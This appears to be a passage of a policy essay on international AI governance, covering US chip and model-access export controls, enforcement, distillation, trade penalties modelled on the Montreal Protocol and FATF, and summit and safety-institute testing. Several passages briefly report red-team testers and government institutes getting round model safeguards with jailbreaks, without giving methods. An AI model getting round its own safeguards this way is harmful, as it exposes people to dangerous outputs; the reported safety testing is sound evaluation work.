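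Some of those standards reappeared in individual deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

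A deal can set stricter requirements than a general rule because the buyer badly wants a particular shipment, and the American government can tailor the terms to a particular site. But it has not published these requirements in full, so outsiders cannot tell whether they match the 2025 standards or whether Saudi Arabia faces the same ones as the UAE. The next administration can also easily change them.

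### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

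Officials used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company also pointed out that the US government and the British AI safety institute had helped test the safeguards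 before launch.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Fable's users receive answers to their prompts, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and BIS has held that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The House of Representatives apparently saw a gap, because in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under the export rules. The rules would apply much more easily to the weights themselves, but controlling the weights would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers without affecting ordinary users.

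The Commerce Department first restored access to Anthropic's Mythos for selected American organisations, finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these promises.

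An export control produced safety commitments from a frontier developer, with a penalty attached, in 18 days. It also affected OpenAI, which had received no letter but limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that developers now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release (S&P Global, 2026).

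The weakness was that nobody outside the government knew what a model had to do to pass. The letter set no threshold, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, assesses the risks of frontier models, but that BIS did not need the interagency review that an ordinary licence goes through. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Without such a process, an official could use the same kind of letter to punish a company for political reasons, and an observer could not tell this from a real safety decision.

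### Chips licensed for China

The Trump administration has approved large sales of H200s to China, but few of the chips have arrived. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records on 19 November 2026.

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers asked to export | 3.4 million | House committee's summary of the records |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 | The same records, covering Nvidia and AMD |
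| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Reuters |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 | Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, at an assumed $30,000 per chip |

The first two figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The records do not show deliveries, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) found the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would have brought in $18 billion. Nvidia may not have booked most of them as sales, or the figure may be too high.

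Beijing caused much of the delay in Nvidia H200 shipments to China. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Chinese customs held up the shipments. Deliveries were negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

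On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip limits the day before, but Beijing's refusals would also be enough to explain the halt.

American officials disagreed about whether BIS should have approved the sales. Mast objected that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

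In return for allowing the chip sales, Washington asked for a 25 per cent tariff, tests of the chips and assurances about who would use them. It did not ask the buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to report incidents, though they included Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers. Washington proposed an incident channel in its AI talks with Beijing, but it kept chip controls out of those talks, so it did not use the chips to bargain for the channel.

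### Enforcement

BIS is small for its workload. It had fewer than 600 staff in 2024. In 2023 it handled about 38,000 licence applications and carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide on exports of every kind. Its enforcement budget is $122 million, about a twentieth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. The administration has asked Congress to raise the budget to $301 million, according to S&P Global. The same report cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as finding that by July 2026 BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

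The largest penalties have gone to established companies.

- Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over hard drives for Huawei.
- Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.
- Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

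The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the maximum in an administrative case. If a seller makes a 30 per cent profit on a banned sale and would face a fine of that size, the sale loses money on average once the chance of getting caught passes 15 per cent. Individuals also risk up to 20 years in prison. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers.

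Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers relied on reported cases and their own judgment about how much smuggling goes unreported. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Both estimates are too uncertain to show whether enforcement is improving.

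Location checks could help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, and exporters to report chips that turn up elsewhere. One method is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, too close to be in mainland China. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

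The checks create diplomatic friction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and Chinese officials have since discouraged companies from buying them. A tracking feature would confirm part of that suspicion. It might also be useful later if governments agreed to limit large training runs, because they would need some way to know where the chips were.

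### Why Wassenaar has done little

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a multilateral body for export controls. Its 42 members agree on lists of conventional weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member applies the lists through its own law. The arrangement has never adopted the American performance thresholds for AI chips or a control on model weights.

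The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to adopt new controls on chips or model weights because its members change the control lists by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Russia is a member and has had strong reason to object since Western countries imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither China nor Taiwan belongs to the arrangement, so its members could not settle chip policy even if they all agreed. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinated their 2023 restrictions on chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

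Russia is not the only obstacle. India, Switzerland and Mexico are also members, and they would have been very unlikely to vote for the Diffusion rule, which would have capped their chip purchases. Wassenaar controls items described so that a customs officer or company lawyer can identify them, and it exempts technology already in the public domain. It has no inspectors and no way of judging whether a developer tests its models properly.

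### Pax Silica and the November accord

Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, avoids the veto problem by choosing its members. Taiwan takes part, but Russia and China don't. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China on the supply chains that make AI possible. The alliance's founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces, promotes "trusted technology" and economic security.

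In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports that critics call it non-binding and unfocused and ask why Canada and Mexico are missing. The group has no common control list, and joining does not guarantee a country a chip licence.

In mid-November 2026 the Financial Times reported that nine governments had agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from Chinese interference. The agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, came out of the American attempt to widen Pax Silica, which some EU countries resisted. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying the report, lists the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the UAE. Deccan Chronicle reported ten signatories a day later, perhaps because one more had signed. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands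 and the European Commission to follow within a week, but on 3 December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten.

The United States and nine other countries agreed to identify sensitive technologies and vulnerable infrastructure, share information about supply chain weaknesses, and do more to stop the illicit transfer of AI technology that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they will set up five working groups and that the document imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times raises questions about who will pay for and monitor two related American projects, a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million scheme to verify cargo in Panama.

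The promise on illicit transfers could cover stolen weights, which would make it relevant to frontier safety. But the reported terms do not set a security standard for the companies that hold the weights. Nine or ten governments that buy or make much of the world's advanced chip technology could write one together in the working groups. BIS wrote one on its own in 2025.

### Do the controls make AI safer?

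Supporters argue that training frontier models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so whoever controls the chips can limit how many developers reach the frontier. Fewer developers would mean fewer laboratories to secure and fewer governments to bring into an agreement. A country with a comfortable lead could also take more time for testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the best-known supporters of chip controls on China, though he has a commercial interest because Chinese developers compete with his company.

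The demand for 3.4 million chips is good evidence that the controls hurt. China's factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips for its AI companies, in large part because of the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. It is harder to say how much time the controls have bought. InternetUA cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who think the two countries are moving towards parity in AI and that China could lead in large language models by 2030. But the analysts cannot observe what China would have achieved with unlimited chips, so a narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed.

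The time gained through export controls also helps safety only if somebody uses it for that purpose. None of the American chip rules requires a protected developer to slow down or do more testing, and American companies have mostly used their lead to release models faster. This is the best argument for critics who say the controls protect an advantage rather than safety. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justifies the 2025 rule on national security and foreign policy grounds. Security against hostile states is part of AI safety, but chip controls do not cover a dangerous model trained in California.

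The claim about bargaining power did poorly when it was tested. Washington offered chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, but Beijing held most of them at the border to reduce China's dependence on American technology. James reports that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the market when the first H200s arrived. Beijing was pursuing its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips that were worse. As those chips improve, American offers lose value.

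China has also found leverage in rare earths. In late September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Within two weeks China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, some of which covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much like the American foreign direct product rule. At the end of October the two sides agreed to suspend their measures for a year. Stanciuc reported that China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The tariff truce was due to end the same day, but the two presidents later extended it. A government that wanted to punish unsafe AI development by cutting off chips would have to expect similar controls in return, which would hurt its carmakers and arms manufacturers.

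### Distillation

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or matching its training run. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The questions can go through ordinary accounts, and the answers are only text, so controls on chips or weights do not stop distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

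On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

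If the American official is right, the chip controls have gained less time than their supporters hoped, and American companies have been supplying part of what the controls were meant to withhold. Distillation still needs chips to train the copy and serve it to customers, so the controls would keep some of their effect. The safety problem is that a copy can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's filters and account monitoring work on its own service, but not on a model trained on its answers.

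Export law could cover distillation only if access to a model counted as an export, which is the theory behind the order to Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether that theory would survive in court. BIS does not consider it an export to give a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Enforcement would be even harder. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can track equipment by serial number. Developers would have to identify their customers and spot suspicious patterns of questions themselves, and they already have a commercial reason to do so.

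## Market access as a penalty for unsafe AI

Besides using export controls to restrict what developers need to build AI, governments could restrict their access to customers by refusing AI products from any country that does not hold its developers to a safety standard. Researchers have developed several versions of this idea since 2023, but no group of governments has adopted one. Groups of governments have used similar penalties against ozone-destroying chemicals and money laundering. Those penalties had real effects, mostly on countries that depended on the group's markets or banks more than the group depended on those countries.

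### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) sets out the fullest version of this idea. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leave companies to national regulators, and exclude military AI. Trager works on AI governance at Oxford University, and two of his eleven co-authors were at Microsoft.

1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
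2. Each country turns the standards into law. Its own regulator licenses and inspects developers, large training runs and large data centres.
3. The organisation inspects the country. It checks that the law is in place and that the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. Member governments refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They may also refuse to sell that country chips and other inputs.

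National regulators do the close inspection because countries with leading developers would fear that international inspectors might pass secrets to rivals. A country too small to run its own inspectorate could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

The penalty applies when a country lacks a certificate, so one dangerous model would not trigger it if the home regulator dealt with the developer properly. But even a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers, which is unfair but gives it a strong reason to lobby its government for regulation.

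In the strictest version, a country must impose the trade bans itself to keep its own certificate. International penalties are often weak because each government would prefer that another bear the cost of punishing. Under this rule, a government that spared a trading partner would risk its own market access. Trager and colleagues admit that the same pressure could also drive countries out, since others might follow if a few key markets left.

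Governments would join to sell AI to members, to buy chips from them, and to protect their own citizens from badly regulated foreign models. The scheme borrows from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start and rely on the trade bans to bring in other countries. The 2023 proposal also suggested building on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which is now dormant.

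### Later proposals

Several later proposals rely on restricting access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It proposes limits on the size of training runs, inspectors who at first have continuous physical access to chips, and sanctions and visa bans as well as export controls.

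These plans give more detail on finding chips than on keeping governments compliant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared export control list, with an international authority in effect issuing the licences, and concedes that such an arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether chip tracking and inspection are technically feasible but leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would probably decide whether governments ever used the penalty.

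*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats chip controls as a temporary measure, because better algorithms need less computing power and models with published weights are already in circulation. It proposes instead that a coalition of democracies admit only AI services that can prove they are safe, and use "digital border measures" against uncertified agents. Developers would then compete on verified safety, since they could not sell there without it. The idea is attractive, but it assumes that the coalition has a reliable safety test, and evaluators' joint exercises suggest that they do not have one yet.

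### When losing a market outweighs cutting safety

Suppose a country called Northland has several AI developers, and its government is considering dropping its testing rules. Dropping them would be worth €10 billion a year to the developers, who could skip the tests and release models sooner. The developers also earn €15 billion a year in profit from customers in a group of countries that refuse AI from anywhere without such rules. One large economy in the group accounts for €9 billion of that profit. These numbers are invented.

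| Northland drops its rules (€ billion a year, invented) | The large economy is in the group | The large economy stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cutting safety | +10 | +10 |
| Profit lost in the large economy | −9 | 0 |
| Profit lost in the other members | −6 | −6 |
| Result | −5 | +4 |

Northland keeps its rules only if the large economy is in the group. Otherwise, it drops them even though all the other members punish it as promised.

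The penalty must also be reliable. Even with the large economy taking part, it deters Northland only if Northland expects to lose more than €10 billion, two-thirds of the €15 billion. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that Northland has dropped the rules, and the ban stops 80 per cent of sales, the expected loss is €9.6 billion, which is slightly too low.

Withholding chips could make up the difference. If that cost Northland another €7 billion, the smaller group could impose a total loss of €13 billion, enough to deter it without the large economy. But if the large economy also controls the chips, as the United States largely does, both penalties disappear when it stays out.

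The sums leave out the members' own losses, which grow with the quality of the models they refuse. They also assume that Northland cares mainly about money. A government that expected AI to decide its military position might value a faster programme at far more than €10 billion, and then no plausible loss of customers would deter it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, notably the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosols. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later banned exports to those countries too, and imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as car air conditioners. The original text, on UNEP's *Article 4* page, lets members exempt an outside country that meets the same limits and supplies data to prove it. A later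 version, also published by UNEP, treats a country as outside the treaty for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted.

South Korea is the best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions worked. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korea was expanding its CFC production and could probably have become self-sufficient. Its early estimates of the cost of switching were far above the aid it could expect. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs even if none remained in them. Korea joined in 1992. A year later the members decided that such a ban was not feasible because, for many goods, nobody could detect whether CFCs had been used to make them, so Korea had responded partly to a threat that the members could not carry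 out.

India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol without adequate financial help, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million to cover India and China. The OECD concludes that the fund brought in both countries, and that the trade bans then made joining the best choice for almost every other country. Each new member also shrank the market open to countries outside the treaty. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries outside it had about 120 million people in total.

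Evidence from other treaties supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements and finds that those with more trade restrictions went on to gain more members and amendments. However, governments may have put trade restrictions into the treaties they cared about most. The paper also cites a 2003 study that disputes whether the restrictions made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That finding supports the use of enforcement, but a treaty about trade is different from a treaty that uses trade to enforce something else.

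The Montreal Protocol had favourable conditions. American companies used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, and the US government had wanted international controls for years. Industry found substitutes faster and more cheaply than it had predicted, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Even so, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year by the late 1990s.

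### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates countries on 40 recommendations and on how well their systems work in practice, and it publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have committed to fix them within agreed times (FATF, 2026). The "black list" is for countries that have not taken enough action and do not cooperate.

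Grey-listing penalises a country through foreign banks, which treat it as a risk and may check its payments more slowly, reduce credit or end relationships. The listing itself does not formally restrict payments. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used several kinds of financial data to separate the effect of the listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter for a country with an annual output of $400 billion. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss.

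Estimates vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a larger fall, averaging 7.6 per cent of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. Some older studies found little or no effect. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui measured only the additional effect of formal listing.

Countries change their rules to get off FATF's list. Algeria and Namibia left in June 2026 after completing their action plans, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). The department's October 2025 notice reported the removal of Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa. Trager and colleagues cite a rise in the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But they caution that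 trends in money laundering are hard to measure, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that listing reduces it. Similarly, countries could pass the testing laws required for an AI certificate without their models becoming any safer.

The penalty works because banks apply it to avoid trouble with their own regulators, so no parliament has to vote for sanctions. It also falls on countries that need foreign finance. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade. FATF has been more cautious with a large power. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put the country on either list.

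A grey list of countries for AI would be easier to start than an import ban, because customs officers would not have to identify models. Insurers, banks and corporate buyers could treat developers from listed countries as a higher risk. But the list would work only if buyers feared their own regulators, and few regulators now ask companies where the AI models they use were trained.

### Objections and replies

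Models cross borders as data, which makes an import ban hard to apply. A government can stop a foreign developer from openly selling subscriptions to domestic companies, and it can pressure payment firms, app stores and cloud providers. This would probably stop most large businesses from buying, since they have lawyers and auditors. It would not stop people from downloading published weights, which may have no seller to punish. A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would be harder still. If an engineer uses a foreign model to help design a car door, the door holds no trace of it, just as a circuit board held no trace of the CFCs used to clean it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control frameworks would have to evolve. Members would do better to apply the ban only to AI services and to products that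 run an AI model.

Governments could also use certification to protect their own companies. They might write standards that only domestic developers could meet, or refuse a certificate during an unrelated dispute. Published standards and independent inspections would make this harder, as would a rule like the Montreal Protocol's that exempts countries outside the agreement if they meet the same limits. Trager and colleagues think that bans based on agreed international standards would probably survive a WTO challenge. Poorer countries also complain that rich ones write the rules and then punish those that cannot afford to comply. The protocol's fund addressed this well, and any similar AI scheme should include money and technical help from the start.

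The most serious objection is that the countries with the most dangerous models are also the hardest to punish. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the United States also largely controls the chips. In aviation and finance, big markets discipline smaller countries, but a certification group without the United States would have to discipline a big one by refusing the models its members' companies most want. The United States could also respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over other European rules.

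Defenders can reply that American developers want European and Asian revenue and could press their own government to seek a certificate. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes a similar case in Atlantic tuna fishing, where vessel operators shut out of valuable markets pushed Belize, Honduras, Panama and others to reform and join the convention. But those were small countries with few other markets for the fish, whereas American developers have a very large home market.

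A better response is to offer the leading country terms it would accept. Two game-theory studies disagree on whether a country that is far ahead would sign an AI agreement, because they assume different agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a treaty that gives both sides an equal outcome, so a leader confident of winning may prefer to race, though the other side could persuade it to sign by offering concessions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium that doesn't change the leader's chance of winning, and finds that a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause.

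In this example of the moratorium model, which uses invented numbers, winning is worth 1 and coming second is worth 0. If the leader races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning double, but winning that way carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

- A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning gets 0.6 by pausing. By racing it raises that chance to 75 per cent, so it will pause only if catastrophe is at least as bad as winning is good.
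- A leader with an 80 per cent chance gets 0.8 by pausing. Racing raises that chance to only 89 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe brings its value back down to 0.8, even if catastrophe is no worse than coming second.

Trager and colleagues make a similar concession to powerful countries when they suggest reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries. Reserved seats would make membership easier for the United States and China to accept, though other countries would find it harder to justify.

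If the United States and China agreed on a standard, market penalties would become much more useful, because the two could apply them to everyone else. A developer could not escape the rules by moving to a country without them and selling back into the large markets. The Montreal Protocol was partly designed to prevent this kind of relocation, and the OECD found very few cases of CFC producers moving to avoid the protocol.

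## Summits and safety institutes on the same tests

A group of countries that wanted to refuse unsafe AI would need a safety standard and somebody able to test models against it. Governments have mostly looked for both outside trade forums, in international summits and AI safety institutes. They created these venues for frontier AI, so safety does not have to share the agenda with tariffs. But a summit cannot punish a country that ignores its declaration, and almost no institute can make a developer hand over a model.

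### Four summits and a fifth

Britain started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the theme.

| Summit | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with both the US and China, would study frontier risks together; some governments and developers agreed on government testing before release | An interim scientific report and two full editions; the first published pre-release tests a year later |
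| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments would link their institutes and propose shared risk thresholds; companies would publish safety frameworks | A network of institutes by November 2024; no shared thresholds; frameworks from 12 of 20 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and UK did not | Little on frontier safety to carry out |
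| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration centred on sharing AI's benefits; developers promised data on how people use AI and tests in more languages | No duty on dangerous capabilities that anyone could check |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Planned theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | |

The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced nearly all the safety results. The scientific report that governments asked for at Bletchley has become the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. It gives rival governments a common account of the evidence. The failure to set risk thresholds matters more. At Seoul, ministers said they would work out by the next summit when a model's risks become severe. They had no answer by the Paris summit, and developers still set their own limits.

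In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that countries would win in AI by building it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The British government refused to sign the summit statement for almost the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

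Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that responsible development will be one of its two priorities, alongside innovation and social progress. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will organise it on a budget of about six million francs, which is more than half of what the United States spends on its AI testing centre in a year.

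### What companies promised, and how many did it

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Each signatory also promised to publish a framework explaining those thresholds by the Paris summit. Nine months after that summit, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

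In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The criteria draw on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best features of all the other frameworks would have reached 52 per cent, so part of the shortfall comes from not adopting what competitors already do. They allow that low scores may be natural in a young field. More seriously, they found that many promises are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

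Companies did somewhat better on an earlier set of promises, under a more lenient test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It breaks the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and gives a point only if public documents show that the company did what the excerpt describes. The average company scored about half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing.

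That method counts silence as failure, which is harsh when it comes to security, because companies have good reasons not to publish their defences. But if they don't, outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one. The White House study measures whether companies did what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assess whether the promises were any good.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both companies made these changes openly and broke no rule. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company under commercial pressure can loosen them without leaving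 the agreement.

### What a safety institute can do

A government test before release usually goes as follows.

1. The developer agrees to give the institute access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024.
2. The institute's staff try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as help with pathogens or hacking, and try to get round the safeguards.
3. They tell the developer what they found, and sometimes publish part of it.
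4. The developer decides whether to release the model.

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of their tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on sale for four weeks. The American team got round the safeguards it tested in most cases. Anthropic broke no rules by releasing the model before the results were published, because the test had no pass mark and the institutes had no power to delay the release.

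Institutes can test models with public weights without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the American institute tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way. Using a common jailbreak, it got the most secure one to answer 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

The British institute is the largest. It belongs to the government's science department, publishes its testing software for anyone to use, and advises ministers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which no longer included bias. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The EU's AI Office can do all three because the AI Act makes it a regulator as well as an evaluator.

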